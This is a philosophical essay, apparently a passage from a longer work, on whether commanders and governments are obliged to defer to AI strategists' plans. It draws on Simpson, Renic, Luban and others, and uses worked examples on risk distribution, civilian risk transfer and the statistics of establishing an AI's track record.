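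The convoy case does not show that anyone has a duty to defer. An admiral could read the tables, follow the reasoning about torpedoes and detection, and agree. He would then be acting on his own judgment. An AI strategist, however, may recommend a plan that nobody on the staff can understand.

### Move 37 and the value of surprising plans

Thomas Simpson, who developed the tolerance-level account of autonomous weapons with Müller, takes up this harder case in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. He begins with the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to surround more territory than the other. There are far too many possible games for any computer to check them all.

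In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, recalled thinking, "It's just bad; we don't know why". He later said that the move made all the earlier stones work together. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

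Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and offers two explanations for it. First, AlphaGo had played against itself on a scale that no person could match and had kept whatever worked, including kinds of move that people had dismissed as unwise. Second, it chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Given an 89 per cent chance of a crushing win and a 90 per cent chance of a narrow one, it would choose the narrow one. Human players like to win by a lot and treat a large expected margin as a rough sign that they are winning, which sometimes misleads them.

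Simpson expects AI systems in military headquarters to behave similarly. Many of their recommendations will match or slightly improve on what the commander would have done, while others will look wasteful or dangerous. He imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town. Doctrine calls for soldiers on foot, because tanks are vulnerable to enemy infantry in streets. The system may have calculated that there is almost no enemy infantry nearby and that a tank can cross the town before the enemy finishes fortifying positions that block a crucial bridge, but the commander may see only the recommendation.

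Simpson thinks the greatest advantage probably lies in these surprising plans, since they can exploit an enemy's mistakes in ways the enemy does not foresee. A simpler reason is that the AI can improve on the commander's decisions only where the two disagree. Suppose they agree on 80 decisions out of 100, and of the other 20, the AI's plan is better in 15 and hers in five. If she follows the AI only when it agrees with her, she gains nothing from it. If she always follows it, she gets 15 better plans and five worse ones. She would do better still if she could pick out the five, but she would need some way to tell a brilliant plan that looks bad from one that is bad.

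Simpson argues that when an AI system's plan breaks the accepted rules of military decision-making, a commander can judge it only by the system's general reliability. He adds that nobody can know in advance whether such a plan carries less risk than a human one, which is a serious difficulty for premise 4.

A brilliant plan may also be dangerous for the soldiers who carry it out. Simpson describes simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0 against a human. The AI favoured a head-on gunshot, which human pilots avoid because the two aircraft fly straight at each other and may collide. A system that seeks only to win may find plans that are brilliant partly because they sacrifice lives that a human commander would try to save. Premise 3 requires both success and lower risk, so the AI's designers would have to make it count soldiers' lives as well as victories. Simpson himself says that the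 choice of what a system should optimize is likely to matter a great deal outside games.

Simpson's account also changes who is responsible for the outcome. He imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defences shoot at 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. She has formally approved every shot, but she had no time to judge any of them, so it would be unfair to blame her for a mistake. Simpson thinks a surprising plan weakens a commander's responsibility in a similar way. If the commander uses an authorized system within its guidelines, any blame for a bad result falls mainly on the institutions that authorized and regulate it. The comparison is imperfect because a commander may have hours to think. Still, if following the system moves responsibility to those institutions, a commander who overrides it seems to take that responsibility back.

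### Patients and soldiers

Simpson considers an objection from medicine. Several bioethicists argue that AI systems that advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment can damage trust and leave patients with less say in their own care, even if the systems produce better results than doctors do. A patient may want to know why a treatment is right for her, and may refuse one that nobody can explain, even though refusing makes a bad outcome more likely. Simpson accepts that she is entitled to refuse, because she bears the risk.

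A commander who demands an explanation puts other people at risk. Her soldiers must obey her orders. In a professional army they consented to danger when they enlisted, but nobody asks for their consent to each plan. Simpson argues that, in return, their superiors have a duty of care to expose them only to the risk needed to achieve the campaign's objectives, and may not give up better results for "softer" values such as being able to explain a decision. He concludes that "commanders have a duty to comply" with an AI's recommendation if their military knows that it would achieve their objectives better and with less risk to both their personnel and civilians.

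Simpson reaches this conclusion from the duty of care and does not cite Strawser. But his duty of care is very close to premise 1, and his condition that the military must know of the advantage serves the same purpose as premise 4. His chapter therefore independently supports the reconstructed argument, at least for commanders in the field.

The contrast between patients and soldiers is persuasive where an explanation would only satisfy the commander's wish to understand. It would be hard to tell a soldier's parents that their son died because his general disliked taking advice she couldn't understand. The contrast may be stronger for conscripts, who never consented to serve. But an explanation can reveal errors. If the system recommends the tank because it is using last week's enemy positions instead of today's, a staff officer who sees its reasons may notice. In that case the demand for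 an explanation protects the soldiers, and Simpson's argument gives no reason to drop it. How much it protects them depends on how often people catch real errors and how often they reject good plans because the reasons seem strange.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, agrees with part of Simpson's conclusion. He argues that refusing to use AI where it could reasonably protect friendly forces or reduce harm to civilians may be "a form of dirty hands", meaning that abstaining does not keep a leader innocent. In his view, a commander who prefers a familiar human process to a more precise AI system accepts avoidable harm for the sake of her own moral safety. But he rejects treating the AI's output as binding, and compares trusting an algorithm unquestioningly to ordering an attack based on an unverified report.

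That comparison fits an untested system better than one with a long and relevant record. A ship's captain is not reckless if he changes course on a reliable weather service's forecast without repeating its calculations. Filler's example of an algorithm trained in cities gives a better reason for caution. The algorithm may reliably identify hostile behaviour there, but in the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life. The system works as designed, and the person who relies on it in the wrong place makes the mistake. Simpson also expects a commander to confirm that the system suits the setting. Once she has, he thinks she has little to do except accept the recommendation, whereas Filler would still have her judge the plan itself.

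Simpson applies the duty to spare soldiers unnecessary risk at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, but by "strategic" he means headquarters up to national or multinational theatre commands, which direct the forces in one region. The commanders he describes already have campaign objectives, and they compare plans by how well and how safely each would achieve those objectives. His argument does not cover a government's decision to go to war.

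## How choosing a plan differs from choosing a weapon

Unlike the commanders Simpson describes, a government has nobody above it to set its objectives. Much of its strategic work is setting them itself, by deciding whether to fight, what to demand, what to concede and when to stop. In the fuel depot case, the drone serves a goal already chosen and removes a danger without shifting it to anyone else. A strategic plan, by contrast, may change what the war is for, and it may protect some soldiers by endangering others. Both differences bear on premise 2, that a way of choosing plans is a means, and premise 3, that the AI's plan reaches the same goal with less risk.

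### When two plans end the war differently

Suppose an invader has seized a province, and the state that lost it is fighting a just war to get it back. The general staff proposes to recover all of it, with 5,000 expected deaths among the state's soldiers. An AI strategist recommends recovering two thirds of it and then agreeing to a ceasefire, with 1,000 expected deaths. Assume both forecasts are accurate. The 4,000 additional deaths under the staff's plan are not clearly unnecessary, because the AI's plan would leave a third of the province in the invader's hands.

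Whether the 4,000 deaths are unnecessary depends on the goal. If the goal is to recover the whole province, they are not unnecessary, because the AI's plan doesn't achieve it. If the goal is to keep the invader away from the capital, and either plan would do that, they are unnecessary. Both plans could serve a broader goal, such as a just peace, but people would then disagree about whether a peace that leaves a third of the province under occupation is just. The two plans would leave different people living under foreign rule, so they are not two means to one goal in the way that two aircraft carrying the same bomb are.

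The safest course for soldiers is usually not to fight. If governments left the goal open and compared plans only by safety, a duty to spare soldiers risk would require most of them to surrender. Strawser's principle avoids this result only because it takes the goal as given.

Some strategic decisions still fall within the principle. If the AI's plan also recovered the whole province, left the same government in charge and lost 1,000 fewer lives, it would be better on any reasonable view of what the war was for. The leader could see this without defining the goal exactly. But plans that differ greatly in casualties will often differ in how long the war lasts, which allies join it and where the armies stand when it ends, all of which affect the peace.

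Premise 2 therefore holds for a system that looks for ways to reach a given objective. A system that recommends the ceasefire has, in effect, also judged what the last third of the province is worth. The duty to spare soldiers does not oblige a leader to accept that judgment.

### Setting the trade-offs in advance

A defender of the argument could reply that leaders should state their goal and its trade-offs before they ask for plans. The government might tell the system that recovering the last third of the province is worth up to 3,000 soldiers' lives. Because 4,000 more soldiers would die in the full offensive than under the ceasefire, the ceasefire would be the right choice. A leader who ordered the offensive anyway would expose soldiers to a risk that her own government had judged excessive. If the government had set the figure at 6,000, the offensive would be right. Many people would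 find writing down such a number repugnant, but a government that chooses either plan implies whether it puts the number above or below 4,000.

This reply works well for objectives that are concrete and unlikely to change while the plan runs, such as taking a port before winter. It works less well for a whole war, because a government cannot put a value on outcomes nobody has thought of. For example, the enemy might offer to return the entire province in exchange for a promise never to join a certain alliance. If the government's instructions do not mention alliances, the system must either ignore the offer or decide for itself what the offer is worth.

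Leaders may also have good reasons to change their minds. A government that went to war over territory might learn of massacres in the occupied towns and decide that the last third of it is worth far more than it had thought. It would be odd to hold the government to a figure it set when it knew less.

A leader could abuse this freedom by claiming that her goal had changed whenever she disliked a recommendation. As a partial check, she can give the system her revised trade-offs and ask again. If it now recommends the plan she prefers, the disagreement was about the goal. If it still recommends the plan she rejected, the disagreement was about means, and the argument for deference applies to her. She could keep adjusting the trade-offs until she got the answer she wanted, but she would then have to defend them to her colleagues.

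The reply therefore extends the argument to campaigns whose objectives a government has already settled. It does not extend it to settling the objectives.

### Forecasting whether a war can succeed

Even if an AI strategist should not choose a war's goal, it might forecast whether the war can achieve it. Just war theory requires a reasonable prospect of success, meaning that a state should not go to war when it will probably fail, because the destruction would be for nothing. In a hopeless war, the danger to soldiers does not serve the goal either, so it is hard to see how it could be necessary. A leader who ignored a reliable forecast of failure might wrong those soldiers on much the same grounds as a commander who sends a crew where a drone would do.

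Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that optimism about using AI for such forecasts is largely misplaced. He acknowledges that belligerents have always tended to overestimate their chances and underestimate their losses, and that revenge, fear and frustration have driven states into imprudent wars. An AI system could analyse more information than a human staff, and it has no historical grievances. Renic also mentions technical problems, such as biased data and invented facts, but his deeper objection is about what success means.

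Renic argues that the meaning of success varies so much between wars, and even between stages of the same war, that comparisons across them may be irrelevant. Whether Ukraine can succeed against Russia, for example, depends on whether success means retaking Crimea, recovering the territory Russia has seized since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. If Renic is right, a system that learns from past cases would have little to learn from.

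This objection is strong against a system that reports a single probability of success, but weaker against one that answers separate questions. A government could ask how likely its army is to retake Crimea within two years, how likely the state is to survive, and how many soldiers would die in each case. These questions are hard but factual, and nobody has to agree on a definition of victory before asking them.

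Renic's other doubt applies to the factual questions too. Analysts can count tanks, money and natural resources, but they can't easily measure morale, will or luck. In February 2022 Russian and Western experts widely predicted that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine. If the government in Kyiv had deferred to that forecast, it might have asked for terms at once. A forecast can wrongly favor giving up, and this mistake is easy to confuse with proper concern for soldiers' lives. The experts were human, so the case does not show that an AI system would have done worse. Even an accurate forecast of defeat might not settle whether to fight. The American Catholic bishops, whose 1983 statement on war Renic cites, allowed that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be morally acceptable.

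Renic also worries that leaders will ask the wrong questions. In Vietnam, American decision-makers relied on statistics, especially the enemy body count, and dismissed the importance of Vietnamese history and culture. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory was never in doubt, and Renic thinks a sufficiently sophisticated AI system would have confirmed this. But the country then disintegrated politically. A correct forecast of the military result would have done little to help NATO governments decide whether to intervene.

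One could answer that they should have asked what Libya would look like five years later, and that AI might have helped with that question too. Renic fears that a precise answer to a measurable question makes the other questions seem settled. He offers no evidence from governments that use such systems, but the fear is plausible because officials made the same mistake during the Vietnam War with much cruder tools. He recommends that decisions about force leave leaders time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations, even though this is less efficient. A government that intends to set its trade-offs in advance would need that time too.

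### Whether safer wars would be more frequent

If an AI strategist's plans reliably got fewer soldiers killed, it might make war more common even if it never recommended war, because governments would lose one of their strongest reasons for staying at peace. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, discuss several versions of this objection to autonomous weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls the "body-bag count" one of the greatest inhibitors of military action. The philosopher Peter Asaro is most concerned about democracies, where leaders have to win over a reluctant public and the debate centers on how many of their own people are expected to die.

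On the Blog of the APA, Riesen gives two replies to the objection that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for going to war. First, the objection applies equally to drones, so it gives no reason to accept Strawser's argument and reject Riesen's. Second, it applies to any technology that makes fighting safer. Riesen writes that how far safer wars lower the threshold is "an empirical matter", and that the objection lacks support until someone argues seriously that autonomous weapons would differ from earlier technologies in their effect on it.

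He is right that the question is empirical, but while it remains open it favours neither side. Strawser's principle does not require means that make the world worse, so a large enough effect would defeat the duty. Suppose a state fights one war a decade and loses 1,000 soldiers, and AI planning would cut the loss to 500. The state would lose fewer soldiers overall as long as it fought fewer than two wars a decade. But if each war still killed as many foreign civilians as before, any increase in the number of wars would leave more of them dead.

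Blanchard and Taddeo reject the objection for different reasons. Just war theory permits war only as a last resort, however easy war becomes. A leader who fights without properly trying the alternatives acts unjustly, whether or not a new weapon made war more tempting. They also doubt that anyone can calculate how a weapon will affect the length and severity of a series of future wars. These are good replies to the claim that the weapons are in themselves contrary to just war theory, but they are less helpful to a government deciding whether to acquire an AI strategist, because it has to consider how its successors will probably behave as well as how they ought to.

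Once a war has begun, the objection gives a leader little reason to override the AI. Rejecting a safer plan today would do little to prevent a war ten years from now, and it would certainly endanger her soldiers. Unlike a weapon, an AI strategist might also forecast that a war will fail, or that it will take more lives or money than its supporters claim. Given the history of overconfidence that Renic describes, such forecasts could prevent some wars. We can only speculate about whether they would prevent more wars than safer plans would encourage.

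### Three companies

A drone keeps the pilot safe without putting anyone else in his place, but changing a plan usually shifts risk from some soldiers to others. According to Simpson, an AI's plan that falls outside the usual range of human plans will lower the risk for some soldiers, perhaps because they now belong to a larger formation or because the commander is holding back a larger reserve. It will almost inevitably raise the risk for others, and the soldiers affected may never find out.

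Suppose a commander has three companies of 100 soldiers each. The human plan and the AI's plan are equally likely to take the objective, and the table shows each soldier's risk of death.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human plan | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30 |
| AI's plan | 2% | 2% | 20% | 24 |

If Strawser's principle is read as a duty to each soldier, the commander violates it whichever plan she orders. If she orders the human plan, the soldiers in companies A and B can complain that she exposed them to a 10 per cent risk when a 2 per cent risk would have achieved the same goal. If she orders the AI's plan, the soldiers in company C can complain that she doubled their risk when the human plan would have worked just as well.

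Restricting the principle to cases where other things are equal does not solve this problem. Other things are not equal here, since the AI's plan protects two companies at the expense of the third, so the principle would not apply and a leader who overrides the AI would not breach it. Premise 3 is similarly ambiguous, because "less lethal risk to the people under orders" could mean less risk in total or less risk for each of them. The AI's plan lowers the total risk, with six fewer expected deaths, but does not lower the risk for each person.

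### Ways to repair the principle

The simplest repair is to minimise total expected deaths, so the commander would choose the AI's plan, with 24 expected deaths instead of 30. Simpson seems to favour this reading, since he says soldiers should run only the risk "necessary for the military, collectively," to achieve its objectives. Armies often act this way. A commander may leave one company behind to hold off the enemy while the others withdraw, and few people would say she wronged that company if the alternative was to lose far more soldiers.

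But counting only total expected deaths sets no limit on how unevenly a commander may spread the danger. A plan that sent 23 soldiers to certain death and kept the other 277 safe would count as better than the AI's plan, because it has one fewer expected death. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from Lenman that raises the same worry, in which a policy saves lives overall by endangering a million people. The alternative halves everyone's risk but leaves nine more expected deaths. Lenman's principle favours the alternative, because he thinks that those who impose risks must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected. His example concerns a general population, whereas soldiers accept on enlisting that orders may put them in more danger than their comrades. Company C therefore has a weaker complaint than the million people in Lenman's example, but a doubled risk of death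 is still a serious complaint.

A second repair is to judge the risk before anyone knows which company each soldier will be in. If each soldier has an equal chance of being in each of the three, the AI's plan gives everyone a risk of (2 + 2 + 20)/3, or 8 per cent, and the human plan gives everyone 10 per cent. Every soldier would then have reason to prefer the AI's plan. The same reasoning works if the companies take turns. Over three similar operations, with each company taking the dangerous role once, a soldier's chance of dying would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80), or about 23 per cent, under the AI's plan and 1 − 0.90³, or about 27 per cent, under the human plan.

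Large convoys suited this kind of reasoning because no crew could know which ship a torpedo would hit. An AI strategist might spread the danger less evenly and keep giving the worst role to the least experienced company, because losing that company would weaken the army least. Those soldiers' risk would have been above 8 per cent from the start. This repair also conflicts with evidence-relative risk, because the commander knows exactly who is in company C when she gives the order and would have to ignore that. Her best defence would be that she is following a policy her soldiers had good reason to accept when the army adopted it. That defence works only if the army actually rotates the dangerous jobs or assigns them by lot.

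A third repair requires that the new plan make nobody worse off. It rules out the AI's plan, which raises company C's risk from 10 to 20 per cent, but would allow a plan with risks of 2, 2 and 10 per cent. This gives every soldier strong protection, but the result depends on which plan came first. If the army had already adopted the AI's plan, the rule would prevent a switch to the human one, because that would raise the risk for companies A and B from 2 to 10 per cent. Almost any change of plan puts somebody in more danger, so under a strict version of this rule commanders could hardly ever improve a plan, even a bad human plan that another officer knew how to fix.

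A leader can sometimes avoid choosing between the repairs by asking for another plan. Suppose the system can find one that gives all three companies an 8 per cent risk. It has the same 24 expected deaths as the system's first plan, and every soldier is safer than under the human plan, so it is preferable to the human plan under all three repairs. Simpson and Müller reach a similar view about risk in general. They hold that if two policies lead to the same number of expected deaths, the one that spreads the risk equally is preferable, but that it would be wrong to refuse to protect some people only because one cannot protect everyone.

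If no such plan exists, the repairs lead to different conclusions. Philosophers have long disputed whether benefits to some people can outweigh losses to others, and one can argue for deference without resolving that dispute. But anyone who claims that an AI's plan is safer for "the soldiers" has to say whether that means all of them together or each of them, a question that did not arise with the drone.

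### Civilians and the soldiers' share of the risk

A plan can also move risk from soldiers to civilians. This is harder to defend, because civilians have not enlisted and are not under the commander's orders. Walzer gives the example of Frank Richards, who fought in France in the First World War and had orders to throw grenades into cellars in case German soldiers were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though any Germans could then come out shooting. Walzer thinks Richards did no more than one should expect of a soldier.

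Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, defends a version of this view and gives a way to compare the risks. His "risk transfer ratio" is the extra risk that a choice imposes on civilians, divided by the risk that it spares soldiers. Luban supposes that shouting a warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury if there are Germans in the cellar, and that a grenade thrown without a warning is certain to kill or injure any civilians there. If only one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, the warning exposes Richards to a 5 per cent risk, while throwing the grenade without one exposes any civilians in the cellar to a 100 per cent risk, so the ratio is 20 to 1.

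Luban holds that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal worth, so soldiers should not spare themselves a smaller risk by imposing a larger one on civilians. The size of the soldier's own risk matters too. If the warning really gave Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury, Luban thinks giving it would be heroic rather than a duty. But he argues that soldiers must sometimes accept more risk than they spare civilians, because risk is part of their profession and their own violence endangers the civilians.

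The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin instead rank a state's own civilians above its soldiers, but its soldiers above foreign civilians outside its effective control. Luban replies that an army has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy, but that everyone has a duty not to kill innocent people through their own violence. That second duty applies equally to foreigners, just as drivers must be as careful abroad as at home.

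Abbate (2014) rejects the principle that soldiers must take risks to protect all innocent civilians. She argues that it would require soldiers to violate their duty of obedience and loyalty, and to go beyond their special obligations to their comrades, their state and the people it protects. It would also conflict with US military commanders' primary obligation to protect the lives and welfare of their own soldiers. She concludes that nobody can reasonably expect them to follow the principle until the military's goals, values and policies change radically.

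Suppose an AI's plan would save six soldiers in a force of 300 but kill nine more civilians in a foreign town of 9,000. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking supports the plan, as long as the harm to civilians is not disproportionate under the law. Abbate's view that commanders have a primary obligation to their soldiers also supports it, although that obligation may have limits. Walzer would want the soldiers to accept more of the risk, as long as the danger to them was not extreme. Simpson and Müller's test for autonomous weapons, if applied to plans, would rule this one out because it raises the risk to non-combatants.

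Luban's ratio depends on whether one counts expected deaths or risk per person. The plan is expected to kill nine more residents and save six soldiers, a ratio of 1.5, which is too high. But each soldier's average risk falls by two percentage points and each resident's rises by a tenth of a point, a ratio of only 0.05. Luban's calculation for Richards compares one soldier with one civilian, so it does not show which measure to use for a whole town. Expected deaths seem the better measure here, because the per-person measure would allow a plan to kill hundreds of civilians to save six soldiers if the city were large enough.

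Luban also distinguishes between soldiers and the officers who write their rules of engagement. A soldier in danger has a natural reason to prefer his own life, but an officer at headquarters deciding how much danger the soldier should face lacks that reason. A leader choosing between plans is in the officer's position, so she cannot appeal to self-preservation to defend a plan that moves risk onto civilians. Abbate's argument is also weaker at this level because it depends partly on what commanders owe their soldiers in today's military. A government that tells an AI strategist how to weigh soldiers against civilians helps decide what commanders' roles will be.

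Luban criticises the idea that soldiers' lives are worth more because soldiers are also military assets. He calls this double counting, since it adds a soldier's usefulness to the value of his life but adds nothing comparable for anyone else. A system built to win wars could easily make this mistake without anyone intending it, by counting a soldier's death as a loss of fighting strength as well as a death. It would then recommend plans that protect soldiers too much at civilians' expense. A commander who rejected such a plan would leave her soldiers in more danger, but she would not breach Strawser's principle, which does not require her to protect them by unjust means.

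## What it would take to show that an AI strategist is superior

Suppose a government has settled its objective and told an AI strategist how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Under the argument for deference, a leader who overrides the system still wrongs nobody unless she has sufficient evidence that the AI's plan would work at least as well as her own, with less danger to her soldiers (premise 4). Such evidence is easy to get for a drone but hard to get for a strategist.

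### Protection by design and protection by prediction

A drone protects its pilot because the pilot is not in it, so we don't need data on shootdowns to know that one won't kill him. An air force does need to test whether the drone can hit a fuel depot, but depots don't move, and it can repeat the test as often as it can afford.

An AI strategist's design does not protect soldiers as directly as a drone's does. Its plan saves lives only if its predictions about other people come true, for example that the enemy's reserve will stay north of the river or that a surrounded garrison will surrender. An enemy who guesses the plan will try to make those predictions false. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article critical of AI in command, quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz as saying that war directs the will at "an animate object that reacts".

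*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends extra scrutiny for any military system that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. A forecast of where a ballistic missile will land meets that condition. Meteorologists have long measured the weather, which also follows physical laws, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions are harder to observe than the weather and less well understood. Probasco and colleagues report that few combat models without a basis in physics have ever been adequately validated, although commanders still use them to help them think.

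Better data would not remove all the uncertainty. After thousands of tosses, one can be almost sure that a coin is fair and still have no idea how it will land next. An enemy choosing between two roads may be equally unpredictable, perhaps on purpose. Skill still matters, because a good player can beat an opponent with bad habits over many rounds without predicting any single move. An AI strategist could be superior in this way, but showing it would take many rounds.

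### Few cases and no second attempt

There are few cases on which to judge a strategist. The International Crisis Behavior project, which catalogues confrontations between states, lists 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, or about five a year worldwide. Crises between two nuclear-armed states are much rarer. In a chapter on historical case studies, Bennett writes that the small number of nuclear close calls sharply limits how well standard statistical techniques can assess the risk of nuclear use.

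The crises that do happen are also an unrepresentative sample, and *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection among the problems of studying them. A state that expects to lose a confrontation may back away before it starts, so a very good strategist might have few crises on its record. Cases also differ so much that success in a border dispute may reveal little about how to run a blockade. No government fights enough similar wars to compare them the way Allied navies could compare 114 convoys that crossed the same ocean in nine months.

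Even a long list of cases would show only the results of the plans that were followed. If a leader follows the AI's plan and 2,000 soldiers die, she cannot fight the campaign again with the staff's plan to see whether more would have died.

### Whether anyone can know that a surprising plan is safer

This missing half creates a tension in Simpson's argument. His duty to comply applies only when a commander's military knows that the AI's plan is better and safer. Yet he calls the comparative risk of a surprising plan "unknowable" in advance, and he adds in an endnote that it remains so afterwards, because nobody tried the alternative. The duty then seems not to apply to surprising plans, which are where he expects the AI to help most.

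Simpson's two claims are compatible if one is about individual plans and the other is about averages. An army might know how an AI system's plans compare with its staff's plans on average, even though nobody can know how a particular plan would have compared with its rival. Similarly, doctors cannot tell whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug, but a trial that assigns the drug at random can show that it helps patients on average.

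An army could test supply routes in a similar trial. A coin toss would decide whether the unit on each of 400 supply runs followed the staff's route or the AI's. If the units on the AI's routes lost significantly fewer soldiers, the army would know that those routes were safer on average, though it could never say which soldiers the AI had saved. Knowing the average would be enough, because the principle of unnecessary risk concerns evidence-relative risk. A commander who knew the result, and knew nothing special about today's run, would have to regard the AI's route as safer.

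Judges make many similar decisions about bail, which is whether to release a defendant before trial, and machine learning models can learn from them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research from 2017 which estimated that such models could reduce crime by as much as 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Unlike an opposing army, defendants do not study the model and change tactics in response.

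Simpson considers the reply that a commander will have trained with her system and will know how far to trust it. He agrees that training reduces the need for trust but doesn't think it removes that need. Soldiers on exercise do not face their actual enemy, and only a "two-way range", where the targets shoot back, shows how that enemy will respond. The enemy also changes its methods as a war goes on, so the system's record goes out of date.

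A system's overall record may also come mostly from plans much like those the staff would have ordered. Suppose 95 of its 100 plans were like this and five were surprising. If all 95 ordinary plans succeeded, the record looks excellent, but a commander considering a sixth surprising plan has only five relevant cases. To support a duty to follow surprising plans, an army would have to count them separately, which would further reduce an already small sample.

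A track record can therefore resolve the contradiction in Simpson's argument. An army could collect one for frequent, similar operations, but doing so for strategic decisions would be difficult because it would take so long.

### How many crises would be enough

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication can have a real probability even if none of their patients has had it. If there have been no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

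The formula estimates the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If each case has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small. The table below uses the exact equation for ten crises, because the approximation is inaccurate for so few cases.

| Crises without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
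|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

An AI strategist would need to go through about 300 crises without a failure to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100. At the rate crises occur in the International Crisis Behavior project's data, this would take about 60 years, even if the system advised a government in every crisis in the world. A single failure would raise the number of crises needed to about 470.

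Two states in the same confrontation share much of its outcome, so they do not provide two independent tests. Counting each state's part in a crisis separately would reach 300 sooner, since the project lists 1,131 crisis actors, but the tests would not all be independent.

Go is very different because its rules are the same in every game, so each game is a fair test of the same skill. According to Simpson, AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played itself 4.9 million times in training and then beat the original program 100–0. By the same formula, that score means AlphaGo Zero would lose fewer than about 3 games in 100 to that opponent.

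The calculation assumes that the crises are independent, that the probability of failure stays the same, and that observers can recognise a failure. None of these assumptions holds in war. Five crises with the same adversary over the same strait are closer to one test than to five. An adversary may study the system's earlier advice to learn how to exploit it, and the developer may replace the system with a version that has no record. A crisis that ends quietly may still lead to a war ten years later. Leaders may also inflate the record by consulting the system only when they expect things to go well.

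However, premise 4 requires only that the AI be better than the leader. If human leaders failed in one crisis in five, 14 crises without a failure would be reasonable evidence that the AI did better, because a strategist with the human failure rate would have only a 4.4 per cent chance of matching that record (0.8¹⁴). Rates of common mistakes are much easier to compare than rates of rare disasters, although rare disasters may matter more. But the human failure rate would have to come from the same limited historical record.

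A defender of deference could also object to the 95 per cent standard itself. It is a convention for reporting findings, but a leader choosing between two plans has to pick one whether or not the evidence meets it. Suppose she knows that human leaders fail in 20 per cent of crises, and thinks it equally likely that the AI fails in 10 per cent or in 30 per cent. If the AI then gets through five crises without a failure, she should be about 78 per cent confident that its rate is the lower one. She should then expect it to fail in about 14 per cent of crises, so on her evidence its advice is less risky than a human's.

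This objection succeeds against anyone who would ignore the AI until it had a record of 300 crises. But when the record is short, the result depends mostly on what the leader already believed, and she needs good grounds for that belief too. If she had begun with only a one in five chance that the AI was the better kind, the same five crises would leave her estimate of its failure rate at about 21 per cent, slightly worse than the human rate.

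Details within a case can help. Bennett points out that case studies follow Bayesian logic, in which an investigator revises an initial estimate as evidence comes in, and that they do not need many cases. If a system correctly predicted before an offensive that the enemy would retreat, which bridges the enemy would destroy, and in what order, that would be better evidence of understanding than a count of victories alone.

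### When the leader and the AI disagree

Even if good evidence showed that the AI was more accurate, a leader might think that her disagreement with a particular plan was reason enough to reject it. Suppose she faces 100 decisions, each with two options, exactly one of which is right. The AI chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time and she does 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

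| | Leader right | Leader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those, or 69 per cent. (When both are wrong, they have picked the same wrong option, so they agree.)

Her disagreement therefore counts as evidence, and it lowers the chance that the AI is right from 90 per cent to 69 per cent. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar view, that a person should treat a reliable AI system's output as a "contributory reason" and combine it with her own reasons instead of replacing them. In this example, the AI's judgment gives odds of 9 to 1 for its choice and hers gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Together they give odds of 9 to 4 in the AI's favour, so she still has to follow the AI even after giving her own judgment its full weight.

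In practice, their errors would not be independent, because both would rely on many of the same intelligence reports. This would change the 69 per cent figure, but the AI would still be right more often than the leader when they disagree. Of 100 cases, the AI is right in 90 and the leader in 80, so after subtracting the cases in which both are right, the AI is always ahead by ten. If the AI errs only when she does too, they disagree in ten cases and the AI is right in all of them. If they never err in the same case, they disagree in 30 and the AI is right in 20. The AI is therefore right in at least two thirds of their disagreements. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in war some do more harm than others.

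Even if the AI is right in most disagreements, the leader can be right more often than the AI in a subset she can recognise. Suppose six of the 26 disagreements arise in situations unlike anything in the AI's training data, and she is right in five of them. In the other 20, the AI is right in 17. If she always defers, she gets 90 of the 100 decisions right. If she overrides the AI only in the six unfamiliar cases, she gets 94 right. If she overrides it in six disagreements picked at random, she can expect to get only about 88 right.

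There are good reasons to expect AI systems to do worse in unfamiliar situations. Probasco and colleagues recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. People knew there was a pandemic without checking the models' predictions. A leader may likewise know that an ally has just changed sides, or that the enemy has a weapon that has never been used before. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* adds that AI predictions tend to deteriorate where data is sparse, as with nuclear war, or has been manipulated.

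But a situation that is new to the AI may also be new to the leader. No living leader has directed a nuclear war, for example. She has reason to trust the AI less in an unfamiliar case, but she has reason to override it only if her own judgment is more reliable there.

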